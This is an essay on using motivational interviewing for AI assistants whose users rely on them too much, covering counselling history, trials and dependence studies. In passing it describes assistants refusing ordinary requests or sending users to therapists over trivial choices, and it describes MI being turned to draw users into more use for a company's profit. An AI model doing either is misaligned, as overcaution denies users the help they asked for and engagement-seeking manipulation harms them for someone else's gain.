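# Motivational interviewing and non-directive counselling as models for AI assistants with dependent users

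## Motivational interviewing, non-directive counselling and dependence on AI assistants

Motivational interviewing (MI) is a counselling method in which the counsellor draws out a person's own reasons for changing a habit instead of supplying reasons. William Miller, an American psychologist, developed it in the early 1980s while working with problem drinkers, and people in health care, probation, teaching and sports coaching have since adopted it. It may also suit people with a newer habit, relying on AI assistants (general-purpose conversational systems used for work, advice or company) more than they want to. Designers have to decide how an assistant should reply when a user says they rely on it too much.

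A user might ask an assistant about every small decision, such as what to cook, which of two shirts to wear, or how to word a two-line message to a friend. One evening, the user might say that they hate doing this and used to manage without it, then ask whether to go to a party on Saturday. Reliance on an assistant is neutral in itself. It becomes dependence when it harms the user and the user finds it hard to cut back, and this user may be close to that point.

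The assistant can answer the question about the party and ignore the rest, which gives the user what they asked for but adds another decision to those they complained about. It can refuse, which leaves a person who already doubts their own judgement without help or sends them to another assistant. It can lecture the user on the value of thinking for oneself. It can refer them to a friend or a therapist, which is right when the problem is serious but rather excessive when they are choosing a shirt. Or it can ask questions that help the user think, such as what bothers them about the habit or what they would do on Saturday if they had nobody to consult. Motivational interviewing and non-directive counselling both have a lot to offer in designing that last response, but they disagree on whether the counsellor should hope for a particular answer.

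### Rogers and non-directive counselling

Carl Rogers, an American psychologist, developed non-directive, or client-centred, counselling in the 1940s. *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy* (Rogers, 1946) lists six conditions for it. The counsellor treats clients as responsible for themselves and leaves that responsibility with them. The counsellor relies on the client's own drive towards maturity and independence, creates a warm atmosphere in which the client may voice any feeling or keep it back, and sets limits on behaviour but not on feelings. Every technique must convey understanding and acceptance, mainly by reflecting the client's feelings back. Sixth, the counsellor avoids questioning, probing, blame, interpretation, advice, suggestion, persuasion and even reassurance.

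Given these conditions, Rogers expected most clients to explore their attitudes, see their motives more clearly and choose better goals on their own initiative. In one of his examples, a young woman who was unhappy in her dormitory came to see something of her own dependence over three interviews and began to act more maturely. Rogers was very sure of his view, but he based it on clinical experience and a colleague's analysis of a number of cases, which would count as thin evidence today.

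The sixth condition, if read strictly, rules out nearly everything an assistant might do for the user with the shirts, including asking questions. The assistant could only reflect, perhaps by saying "You're tired of checking everything, and Saturday still feels hard to settle alone." Rogers quoted a young minister who struggled with this restriction while learning the method, because clients did not know what to do next and kept asking for a hint. Users constantly make similar requests of AI assistants.

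### How Miller and Rollnick arrived at MI

Miller trained in a strongly behavioural department in Oregon, but recalls in *The evolution of motivational interviewing* (2023) that someone from Rogers's tradition happened to teach the course on talking to clients that year. Later, in New Mexico, Miller trained nine counsellors in both a behavioural treatment for drinking and empathic listening, and three supervisors ranked them by empathy. According to *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rose, 2009), counsellors' empathy accounted for two thirds of the variation in clients' drinking after six months, half after a year and a quarter after two years. The choice between behavioural treatments mattered far less. A sample larger than nine counsellors would probably have given a lower figure, but the result persuaded Miller that the relationship between counsellor and client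 needed study.

In 1982 Miller took these findings to a clinic near Bergen in Norway. The psychologists there role-played their most difficult clients and kept interrupting his demonstrations to ask why he had picked up one remark and ignored another. Their questions brought out rules he had followed without noticing, chiefly that the client, not the counsellor, should voice the arguments for change. An editor persuaded him to publish the resulting notes, though he objected that he had no data. The article, *Motivational Interviewing with Problem Drinkers* (Miller, 1983), describes motivation as something that happens between people rather than a fixed trait of the client. This directly challenged American addiction treatment, where counsellors often took a drinker's disagreement for denial and pushed harder.

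Stephen Rollnick, a South African who worked in Wales, was already teaching motivational interviewing in Britain by 1989, when he and Miller had neighbouring offices in Sydney. Rollnick told him, "I don't even know if I'm doing it right." They published the first textbook together in 1991.

### Where MI parts from Rogers

Miller and Rollnick (2009), in *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not*, distinguish MI from non-directive counselling. People often equate the two because MI keeps so much of Rogers's approach, but the MI counsellor has a goal, listens for a particular kind of speech, and responds selectively to elicit more of it. Rogers detested the idea of reinforcing some remarks over others, although Miller and Rollnick point out that his own student Charles Truax published findings in 1966 that Rogers did this in his sessions.

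The *Motivational Enhancement Therapy Manual*, by Miller, Zweben and colleagues, compares the two approaches. Therapists used it in Project MATCH, a large American trial of alcohol treatments in the 1990s. The table below paraphrases the comparison.

| | Non-directive counselling | Motivational interviewing |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The client decides what to discuss and where it leads | The counsellor steers towards motivation for change |
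| Advice | The counsellor keeps it out | The counsellor offers it where it fits |
| Reflection | The counsellor reflects without favouring any side | The counsellor reflects selectively, to strengthen certain points |
| Inner conflict | The counsellor explores it as it stands | The counsellor sharpens it, to build motivation |

The manual describes MI as "a directive and persuasive approach". Miller and Rollnick later preferred a gentler word, "guiding". In *Conversations about Change*, Miller and Rollnick (2013) place guiding halfway between directing, where the helper tells people what to do, and following, where the helper only listens. They compare the helper to a guide hired in a foreign country, who does not choose the traveller's destination but does more than keep the traveller company.

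If a user says that checking with the assistant is both calming and humiliating, a non-directive assistant would reflect both feelings equally, while an assistant using MI would focus on the humiliation and ask to hear more about it. The MI assistant would be steering the user towards an outcome that someone has to judge beforehand to be good. Miller and Rose divide MI into a relational element (empathy and partnership) and a technical element (selective encouragement of talk about change). "Directional" is a plainer word for the technical element, since this is the part that steers the user. A few trials have tried to separate the two elements.

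### Ambivalence, and what happens when a helper pushes

Most people who need to change something both want to change and want to stay the same. Miller and Rollnick call this ambivalence and regard it as an ordinary stage on the way to change. A person may express both sides in one sentence, as in "I should decide these things myself, but I feel so much better once I've checked". The first half is change talk (speech in favour of changing) and the second is sustain talk (speech in favour of staying the same).

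Lundahl and Burke (2025), in *Understanding and Applying Motivational Interviewing for Psychological Problems*, sort change talk into seven kinds. Four of them prepare the ground, and in the mouth of the user with the shirts they might run:

- **Desire:** "I'd like to just pick one."
- **Ability:** "I managed fine last year."
- **Reasons:** "I'd get out of the house faster."
- **Need:** "This has to stop."

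The other three are closer to action:

- **Commitment:** "I'll choose dinner myself this week."
- **Activation:** "I'm willing to try."
- **Taking steps:** "I answered two messages today without asking."

Sustain talk comes in the same forms, pointed the other way.

It matters who argues for change, because people tend to trust their own opinions over other people's and form them partly by listening to themselves. Psychologists call this second idea self-perception theory, and the Project MATCH manual sums it up as "As I hear myself talk, I learn what I believe." An ambivalent person already knows the arguments on both sides, so when a helper argues for change, the person argues aloud against it and becomes more convinced by those arguments.

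Helpers often feel an urge to correct people, with good intentions. Miller and Rollnick call this urge the righting reflex (Lundahl and Burke call it the fixing reflex). In their training workshops, Miller and Rollnick ask people to think of a change they feel torn about and then listen to a helper explain why and how they must make it. They estimate that perhaps one person in twenty finds this useful. The rest mostly report feeling angry, defensive, ashamed or powerless. Psychologists use the term reactance for the resistance people show when they feel that someone is threatening their freedom to choose. Lundahl and Burke illustrate it with a game in which one person presses a palm gently against a partner's, and the partner usually presses back.

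This has some experimental support. Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993), in *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, offered 42 problem drinkers a two-session check-up and randomly assigned them to different styles of counselling. In one style, the counsellors tried to persuade drinkers that they had to change and confronted any resistance; in the other, they listened and drew out the drinkers' own concerns. Miller and Rose report that clients in the listening style produced about twice as much change talk and half as much resistance. The same counsellors worked in both styles, so their personalities cannot explain the difference. The more clients resisted, the more they drank up to two years later, though this may be because people with worse problems argue more. Contrary to the theory, the amount of change talk did not predict drinking.

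This is a reason not to lecture the user with the shirts, even if everything in the lecture is true. A lecture is likely to get a reply such as "Stop analysing me and answer the question". MI calls this discord, a complaint about the helper, and distinguishes it from sustain talk, which concerns the change itself. A designer who treats both as resistance will miss the cases in which the assistant's manner is the problem.

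### Four skills and four stages

MI counsellors work mainly with four skills. The example lines are ones an assistant might use with the same user.

- **Open questions** invite more than a yes or no: "What would be different if you made more of these small choices yourself?"
- **Affirmations** name a real strength or effort: "You noticed this pattern yourself and were frank about it."
- **Reflections** give back what the person said (a simple reflection) or what they seem to mean (a complex one): "You've started to doubt choices you used to trust."
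- **Summaries** gather several remarks together: "Checking settles your nerves when you're tired, and you also miss the time when you just decided."

The summary deliberately ends on the wish to change. Lundahl and Burke suggest putting that side last because people tend to respond to whatever they heard most recently, though they offer this as clinical wisdom, not a tested result. They also repeat the standard guideline that counsellors should reflect more often than they ask questions. "Ask questions" is therefore only a rough label for this kind of response, since an assistant that only asked questions would sound like an interrogator.

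The conversation has four stages. In engaging, counsellor and client build a working relationship. In focusing, they agree on what to talk about; with this user, the counsellor would check whether they want to discuss the habit at all or only the party. Evoking draws out why the person might want to change, and planning covers how they could do it. Counsellors move back and forth between the stages as needed, but they try not to start planning before the person has explored their reasons for change. *MI Four Tasks* (2024), a University at Buffalo handout for practitioners, recommends beginning planning only when the person shows signs of being ready, and asking permission before offering suggestions.

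Miller and Rollnick's 2009 article describes a trial with drug users in which the manual required each client to finish a single session with a plan for change. That suited about two thirds of them, who as a group stayed almost entirely off drugs for the following year. The psycholinguist Paul Amrhein later measured how strongly clients had committed themselves throughout the session. Among the remaining third, commitment dropped back to zero when planning began, and these clients went on using drugs often, though half as often as before. A skilled counsellor would have seen them backing away and stopped, but the manual required the planning to continue. An assistant that follows a fixed script would repeat that mistake with every user who was not ready to plan.

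### Measuring the effect

Trials of MI often report results as a standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. Suppose people in a comparison group consult an assistant 20 times a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and people who received MI consult it 18 times. The difference is 2, so the SMD is 0.2. If the second group had averaged 15, the SMD would be 0.5. Dividing by the spread lets researchers compare a trial that counted drinks with one that used a questionnaire.

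If scores follow a bell curve, an SMD also shows where the average treated person would rank in the comparison group. That person would do better than about 50% of the comparison group if the treatment had no effect, about 58% at an SMD of 0.2, and about 69% at 0.5. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Miller's 2023 history puts the average effects of MI in the small to medium range, with wide variation between studies and between counsellors.

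Those averages come mostly from human counsellors working on habits that had nothing to do with the counsellor, such as the drinking Miller treated. The user with the shirts would be discussing their use of the assistant with the assistant itself, so every useful exchange would be another instance of the habit. There is also a conflict of interest, because a company that earns money from an assistant may gain when people keep consulting it. The same skills could be used to draw out a user's reasons for consulting it more, although Miller and Rollnick insist that the change must serve the client and not an organisation, and they consider it unethical to use MI to sell a product.

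However, MI is usually brief, often one or two sessions, and requires only that the person already have some motivation, which this user showed by complaining. The practical question is whether an assistant can use MI to address users' dependence on it, and whether those users then decide more for themselves or just consult it about one more subject.

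## Deciding whether a user's reliance is a problem

The user with the shirts made the assistant's task easier by complaining about their reliance. Most people never mention how much they rely on an assistant, so designers have to decide what else, if anything, should count as a sign of trouble. Heavy use alone is weak evidence of a problem. A programmer who consults an assistant fifty times a day may be good at the job, while someone who asks only one question a night, whether their partner still loves them, may be in difficulty.

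### Wrong answers, lost habits and emotional dependence

Overreliance is reliance that harms the user. It can mean accepting wrong answers, handing over decisions or skills the user would do better to keep, or becoming emotionally dependent on the assistant.

Overreliance is easiest to study when the assistant's answer is wrong, because accepting a wrong answer clearly counts as overreliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts code with a security hole despite knowing enough to catch it. An experimenter can set tasks with known answers, let the assistant get some of them wrong, and count how often people accept the wrong answers.

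A decision about whether to go to a party on Saturday has no correct answer to check it against. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that this lack of a benchmark for life choices and ethical judgements makes overreliance harder to detect and possibly more serious. They also distinguish a single lapse of judgement from overdependence, a lasting habit of using the assistant in place of one's own thinking. Even if an assistant picked a good shirt every morning, its user could lose the ability to choose one.

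Whether that loss matters depends on the skill. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) say that sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS have not lost control over their lives. Ibrahim's group views calculators similarly, since they are reliable and mental arithmetic is a narrow skill. The group worries that people who use AI assistants may lose broader abilities, such as critical thinking, which they also need to notice when the assistant is wrong.

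Emotional dependence has no obvious threshold. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) observes that a limit based on intensity would require someone to decide how much emotional support from an AI is too much. People differ in how much support they need and in who else can give it. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* accepts that a bond with an AI system can support a person's life, and is concerned only about people who repeatedly struggle to adapt that bond in ways that affect their daily lives.

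Practical reliance can also be harmful. For *Frictionless Love* (2026), Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions and sorted the interactions by the role the AI played. Romantic partners were often linked to mood regulation and strong attachment, but disruption of daily life appeared more often with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%). The researchers inferred these signs from what people chose to post, so the percentages describe those communities and not users in general.

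### Judging reliance by its qualities

Nguyen and colleagues built a taxonomy around reliance that has become compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the user's autonomy, rather than setting a limit on use. They derived 14 behaviours that a reader can spot in a transcript from 44 earlier papers, and compiled 35 kinds of harm from a separate search. They kept the two lists separate because a person can rely heavily on an AI companion without being harmed, or be harmed without relying on it much.

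They then applied both lists to 114 transcripts that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, two apps for talking to AI characters and companions. They had already removed transcripts that consisted only of role-play, since what a user says in character may not reflect how they feel. Three to five coders read each transcript independently. The table gives eight of the 14 behaviours. The last column gives the best automated detector's F1 score, which combines the share of real cases it found with the share of its flags that were right (1 is perfect).

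| Behaviour | Instances | Transcripts | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing one's private life | 608 | 35 | 0.85 |
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 | 0.70 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 201 | 22 | 0.91 |
| Depending on it for comfort | 178 | 16 | 0.78 |
| Letting it judge one's feelings | 87 | 13 | 0.93 |
| Claiming that it alone meets one's needs | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Seeing no need to talk to other people | 5 | 5 | 0 |
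| Returning compulsively | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The coders agreed fairly well. The median Krippendorff's alpha for the 14 behaviours was 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Many researchers ask for 0.8 before they draw firm conclusions. Agreement was lowest on compulsive return, at 0.53.

At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63% of transcripts, but this does not show that most of these users were overreliant. The two most common behaviours were talking about one's private life and treating the AI as a companion, and Nguyen and colleagues do not consider either harmful in itself. Only about 10% of users' messages showed any of the 14 behaviours, and five transcripts accounted for 61% of those messages. The coders found harm linked to the AI in 12 transcripts, mostly negative emotions and dependency, but the study cannot show that the behaviours caused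 this harm.

Compulsion is central to the definition, yet the coders found only one instance, and no detector caught it. This is probably because the signs of compulsion are when people come back and whether they had meant to stay away, and transcripts include these only if the user mentions them. The researchers suggest adding usage records and users' own reports. The behaviour closest to that of the user with the shirts is letting the AI judge one's feelings, for example by asking it whether one is overthinking a relationship. Three open-weight models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, detected this well.

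### How common severe dependency is

Sharma and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, studied 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked mainly at disempowerment, which they define as a conversation leading someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. They cite Rogers to support the view that people must discover their own values and that an assistant should not supply them.

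The study treats dependency as an "amplifying factor", a condition that may make disempowerment more likely without amounting to it. After a smaller model had screened out irrelevant conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest on four levels:

- **None:** the assistant is one resource among many, and the user manages normally without it.
- **Mild:** the user checks habitually or feels uncomfortable without the assistant, but still functions as before.
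- **Moderate:** the user has difficulty functioning without it, takes many problems to it, and is distressed when it is unavailable.
- **Severe:** the user cannot get through the day without it.

Severe dependency appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations, and was rarer than severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, which appeared in about 1 in 300. The researchers analysed 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe dependency. If those were all the such conversations in the sample, they made up about 1 in 390. These rates are per conversation, and cannot be converted into a share of users without knowing how many conversations each person had.

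To protect privacy, a model summarised groups of similar conversations. In one severe group, people consulted the assistant about medicine, law, parenting, work and relationships, over 40 to more than 300 exchanges. They asked things like "should I shower or eat first" and worried about reaching message limits. Some kept returning after saying they would act independently. Many dismissed other help, including therapy that had not worked for them. Across the moderate and severe conversations, most users had incomplete human support, and for about a quarter that support had collapsed. Advice to ask a friend would be of little use to those whose support had collapsed.

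Sharma and colleagues report that the model's grades fell within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since it counts "moderate" as a match for "severe". The method also examined each conversation separately, which is a more serious problem for a designer. Someone who opened a new chat to ask about every shirt, meal and text message might be rated "none" forty times in a week.

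User satisfaction does not reliably show whether reliance is a problem. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when people had acted on the assistant's suggestions and regretted it. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Training an assistant on approval alone may therefore reward behaviour that users later regret.

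### Questionnaires and motives

Users can be asked about their reliance directly, but the available questionnaires also have problems. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, researchers have either adapted scales for social media, smartphone or internet addiction or written new ones, and some of these may fail to distinguish emotional from practical dependence. One newer scale, LLM-D12, measures the two separately.

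In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent on chatbots, yet their average score on every dependence scale in the survey was on the "disagree" side. They typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, but session length did not differ significantly between the groups. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship.

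The young adults described mostly practical dependence. They used a chatbot constantly, for nearly everything, to save effort, and they handed over learning and decisions to it. One felt a need to talk to a chatbot before making any decision. The user with the shirts resembles them, and might well score low on an addiction questionnaire. Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales don't measure what young adults mean by dependence.

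Even the self-described dependent group tended to disagree with the statement "I rely too much on AI chatbots". Some of them may have been stating a fact rather than complaining, as people do when they say they are dependent on a car. That difference matters a great deal when an assistant is considering whether to raise the subject.

A person's reasons for using an assistant may be an earlier warning sign than how much they use it. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) asked 114 adults why they used AI. A year later, they measured problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with the person's life. All four kinds of motive (escape, company, entertainment and getting things done) predicted problematic use. Emotional use, such as managing feelings, statistically accounted for most of the link. For people seeking company, it accounted for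 77% of the association, and frequency of use accounted for 22%.

These results call for caution. The average score for problematic use was 1.62 out of 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint, so the study mostly compares people with few problems and people with almost none. The researchers measured emotional use and problematic use at the same time, so they cannot tell which came first. The link between the two may also be partly circular, because the scale they adapted counts turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a symptom. They left out the scale's question about failed attempts to cut down, because another questionnaire in their survey covered similar ground. That question would have been the most useful one for MI, since a person who has tried to cut down already has reasons for doing so.

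AI addiction is not yet a clinical diagnosis, according to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026). The article describes research on posts by people who felt anxious when they tried to quit, or whose work and relationships had suffered. One pattern in the posts was an endless loop of questions and answers, without romance or role-play. The distress in these accounts is real, but because there is no established diagnosis, an assistant should not tell users that they are addicted.

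### What developers count as acceptable

Anthropic and OpenAI have published guidance on how their models should behave, and neither company treats frequent use as a fault. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Anthropic's model to respect users' right to make decisions within their own lives. It also asks the model to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, "without being paternalistic or dishonest". It warns against a rule of always recommending professional help on emotional topics, because a model trained on that rule might learn to protect itself at the user's expense. By this standard, reliance is acceptable when it serves the person over time, which the model has to judge case by case.

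OpenAI has been more specific about emotional reliance. Its Model Spec, the counterpart of Anthropic's document, has a section called "Respect real-world ties". An announcement quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* says the section is meant to avoid patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says ChatGPT can give people a supportive space to process their feelings and guide them to friends, family or a professional when appropriate. The company has also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment and that OpenAI trained the model to discourage exclusive attachment.

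OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) cites the company's commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". "Non-beneficial" leaves open who decides which time benefits the user.

OpenAI's position is close to that of Nguyen and colleagues. Both accept support and treat exclusivity as the warning sign. But the user with the shirts is not attached to the assistant, so guidance on emotional attachment helps little here. Anthropic's broader standard fits better because this user has already told the assistant that the habit is not good for them.

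### Why most flagged users will not be dependent

Suppose an assistant has 10,000 users, of whom 1% are dependent. A designer builds a detector that catches 90% of the dependent users and wrongly flags only 5% of the rest.

| | Dependent | Not dependent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged users, about 15%, are dependent. This can happen even with a good detector, because users who aren't dependent outnumber those who are by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them can produce more flags than the whole dependent group. The chance that a flagged user is dependent is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of users who are dependent, *s* is the share of dependent users the detector catches, and *f* is the share of other users it wrongly flags.

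The true share may be lower than 1%. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users send messages suggesting heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Attachment is not the same as dependence, but if *p* were 0.15%, about 3% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

The same correction applies to the scores in Nguyen's study. The researchers tested each detector on sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour, and they warn that precision would differ at natural rates. For example, users let the AI judge their feelings in about one message in 146. If the detector for this behaviour found 93% of real cases in the test and 93% of its flags were correct, only about 27% of its flags would be correct at the natural rate. The real figure could be higher, because the researchers deliberately made half of the negative examples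 difficult.

Waiting for a second flag reduces false alarms. If the detector's errors were independent, requiring two flags in the example would identify 81 dependent users and about 25 others, so 77% of those identified would be dependent. But errors are rarely independent. A person who is affectionate towards everything, for example, will set off the detector every time. Nguyen and colleagues recommend acting on recurring combinations of behaviours instead of isolated ones, and requiring stronger evidence for more intrusive responses. Limiting access, for example, needs more evidence than asking a question that invites reflection.

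An assistant's opening must therefore suit someone who has no problem. "You seem to be depending on me too much" would be wrong for 85% of the people flagged in the example, and would probably provoke reactance in many of the others. The assistant could instead answer the question about Saturday and add "Which way were you leaning?" This is almost no trouble for a contented user, and it gives a troubled one a chance to say more.

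MI also assumes that the user is somewhat ambivalent about changing, which no detector of dependence can check. Contented users aren't ambivalent, and neither are some users who really are dependent. An assistant that used MI with them anyway would end up lecturing them.

A complaint from the user is better evidence for deciding whether to raise their reliance than a pattern in their behaviour. Suppose 40 of the 100 dependent users complain about their reliance at some point, and 0.5% of the others do. An assistant that responded only to complaints would raise the subject with about 90 people, compared with 585 if it went by behaviour. It would miss 60 dependent users, which is a real drawback. But the 50 or so people who complained without being dependent would hardly be false alarms, because a person who complains about a habit and keeps it up is probably ambivalent about it.

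## What motivational interviewing achieves when people deliver it

Trained counsellors get modest results with MI. A user who is already ambivalent about relying on an assistant still seems a good candidate for it. A program could in principle do better than a counsellor, if only because it is present when the user is about to ask for advice about, say, a shirt, but it would be unwise to plan on better results before a trial has shown them.

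### Alcohol and drugs

Most of the evidence concerns alcohol and drugs. The main review comes from Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research. *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs, or both?* (2023) combines 93 randomised trials with 22,776 participants. In every trial, counsellors met clients individually and face to face, in settings that included universities, clinics, prisons and army recruitment centres.

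The reviewers grouped the trials by what the comparison group received. Some comparison groups received nothing. "Usual treatment" meant screening results, advice to stop and educational material. "Assessment and feedback" meant relevant reading and a chance to ask questions, without counselling. A typical example of the other active treatments was an educational programme about alcohol and drugs.

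The table gives the SMD for substance use, with the reviewers' certainty in brackets. Positive numbers favour MI. Results in bold have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

| MI compared with | Just after the sessions | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | **0.48** (low) | **0.20** (very low) | **0.12** (low) | 0.12 (very low) |
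| Usual treatment | **−0.14** (very low) | 0.07 (low) | **0.12** (low) | 0.06 (low) |
| Assessment and feedback | no data | 0.09 (low) | **0.24** (moderate) | **0.24** (moderate) |
| Another active treatment | 0.07 (low) | 0.05 (low) | 0.08 (low) | 0.03 (low) |

MI usually works a little better than no treatment, but it seldom works better than another serious effort to help. Just after the sessions, the average person who had MI was doing better than about 68% of those who had no treatment. By the medium term, that figure was about 55%. In the earlier example of people who consult an assistant 20 times a day, these effects would mean about five fewer consultations a day at first and about one fewer later.

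Some of the decline across the top row is probably the effect wearing off, but the columns come from different sets of trials. The 0.48 comes from six trials with 471 people, with a confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.89. The 0.20 comes from 19 trials with 3,351 people. Small trials often exaggerate effects, so 0.20 is the safer number to plan with, although the reviewers had very little confidence in either estimate.

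In five trials, MI did slightly worse than usual treatment just after the sessions, but one of the 15 comparisons in the table could easily come out against MI by chance. Even so, usual treatment did about as well as MI overall, which is awkward for the theory. Usual treatment included telling people to stop, and that should have provoked reactance. Perhaps brief advice from a clinician is much milder than the confrontation Miller tested in 1993.

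MI is supposed to work by strengthening motivation, but the reviewers found no clear effect on people's readiness to change. Against no treatment, the SMD for readiness was 0.05 across five trials. Either the questionnaires measure readiness badly or MI helps in some other way. Wray, Traylor and colleagues (2026) say in *Fresh Start*, a plan for a trial with young drinkers, that it is still unclear how MI reduces drinking. One possible mechanism they discuss is discrepancy, the gap a person feels between how they behave and how they would like to behave. In an earlier meta-analysis, clients who reported more discrepancy after a session tended to do better.

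Wray and colleagues also report that earlier reviews put the effect of MI on drinking at 0.25 to 0.53 against no treatment or a placebo, but that reanalyses of the original data suggested smaller, shorter-lived effects for brief versions. These reanalyses were meta-analyses of individual participants' data, which analyse every person's records in the same way instead of combining the averages that each trial published. Wray runs a company that sells virtual reality tools to addiction counsellors, and so has a reason to stress the limits of ordinary counselling, but the Cochrane figures support the same conclusion.

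All these numbers could be too high or too low. The Cochrane reviewers judged 69 of the 93 trials to be at high risk of bias in at least one respect, and they expect future studies to change their conclusions.

### Newer reviews of drinking and exercise

*Effectiveness of brief motivational interviewing for alcohol misuse* (Ho, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 trials from 2015 to 2025, in which adults had one to four sessions. The trials differed so much that the reviewers did not calculate an average effect. MI generally reduced drinking, most consistently among university students and patients in emergency departments. Results were less predictable for people with psychiatric conditions or with problems such as homelessness and poverty. The benefits often faded after six to twelve months. Only three trials had a low overall risk of bias.

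Ho and colleagues suggest that booster contacts, such as phone calls or text messages, might make the benefits last, although they could not separate the effect of boosters from that of extra sessions. An assistant could send reminders at almost no cost, but more contact makes little sense for a person who is trying to consult it less.

For students, the best-known kind of result is a small drop in drinking after a single session. *Motivational Interventions for Reducing Excessive Alcohol Consumption Among University Students* (Serrano-Fernández, Barroso-Corroto et al., 2025) covered 15 trials with 2,389 students and reported 0.55 fewer drinks a day, but only three trials contributed to that figure. A drop of 0.55 a day would come to nearly four drinks a week, yet trials that counted weekly drinks found a drop of just 0.65, which was not statistically significant. The daily figure may refer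 only to days when students drank, or the three trials may be unusual. Students who had MI also scored about one point lower on a questionnaire about alcohol-related problems. This result is more trustworthy because it rests on 11 trials.

The most encouraging recent result is for exercise. *Motivational interviewing increases physical activity for adults with low back pain* (Barrett, Dunford and colleagues, 2026) pooled eight trials with 1,392 people and reported a standardised mean difference (SMD) of 0.57, with a wide confidence interval of 0.10 to 1.03. The SMD averaged 0.75 in the six trials (428 people) that compared MI with active treatment, mostly standard physiotherapy, and 0.09 in the two (964 people) that compared it with no intervention.

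That is the reverse of the Cochrane pattern, and it would be strange if MI were much better than physiotherapy but barely better than no treatment. Those six trials were also the ones in which physiotherapists delivered the MI, so the counsellor's profession might explain the difference, as might the size of the trials. In the three trials that measured movement with a device instead of asking people about it, the average effect was 0.33 and not statistically significant.

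MI had no detectable effect on pain or disability in these trials, even though people reported moving more. A designer could likewise find that a user asks an assistant fewer questions but still feels just as unsure about which shirt to wear.

### Internet and gaming overuse

None of those people were trying to use a technology less. The trials closest to dependence on an AI assistant concern excessive internet use and gaming, and their results range from no effect to an implausibly large one.

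*Motivational brief interventions for adolescents and young adults with Internet use disorders* (Schmidt, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest trial, which took place in vocational schools in northern Germany. The researchers screened 8,230 students and interviewed 937 who scored high on a questionnaire about compulsive internet use. They randomly assigned 497 students with at least two symptoms of addiction to either a brochure on responsible use or up to three telephone counselling sessions. Both groups had fewer symptoms after five and ten months, with no detectable difference between them.

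Only 64% of the students in the counselling group took even one session. The team's earlier report to the German health ministry, *Intervenieren bei problematischer Internetnutzung* (Brandt, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020), describes a benefit after five months among those who did. But students who accept a counsellor's call are probably keener to change, so comparing them with the whole brochure group overstates the effect of counselling. For the 2022 paper, the researchers compared the counselled students with those in the brochure group who would probably have accepted a call. The benefit disappeared, except that after five months the counselled students were more confident that they could change.

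MI may still help with internet overuse, because the trial could have missed a small effect. Even with no dropout, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting an SMD of about 0.25, and MI's usual effects are smaller. Only 301 of the 497 students took part in the first follow-up. The brochure group had also gone through long interviews about their internet use, and the researchers suspect that this alone led some of them to cut back. The trial is still a reason not to offer MI to everyone a detector flags. The researchers had found these students by questionnaire, and more than a third of those offered counselling never took it up.

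People who sought help, on their own or at someone's urging, did much better in another German trial. *Efficacy of a short-term webcam-based telemedicine treatment of internet use disorders (OMPRIS)* (Dieris-Hirche, Bottel and colleagues, 2023) assigned 180 people to a four-week treatment by webcam or to a waiting list. They were about 32 years old on average and spent about 43 hours a week online. Treatment cut this to 28 hours, compared with 39 in the waiting group, and the standardised mean difference (SMD) for symptoms was 0.92.

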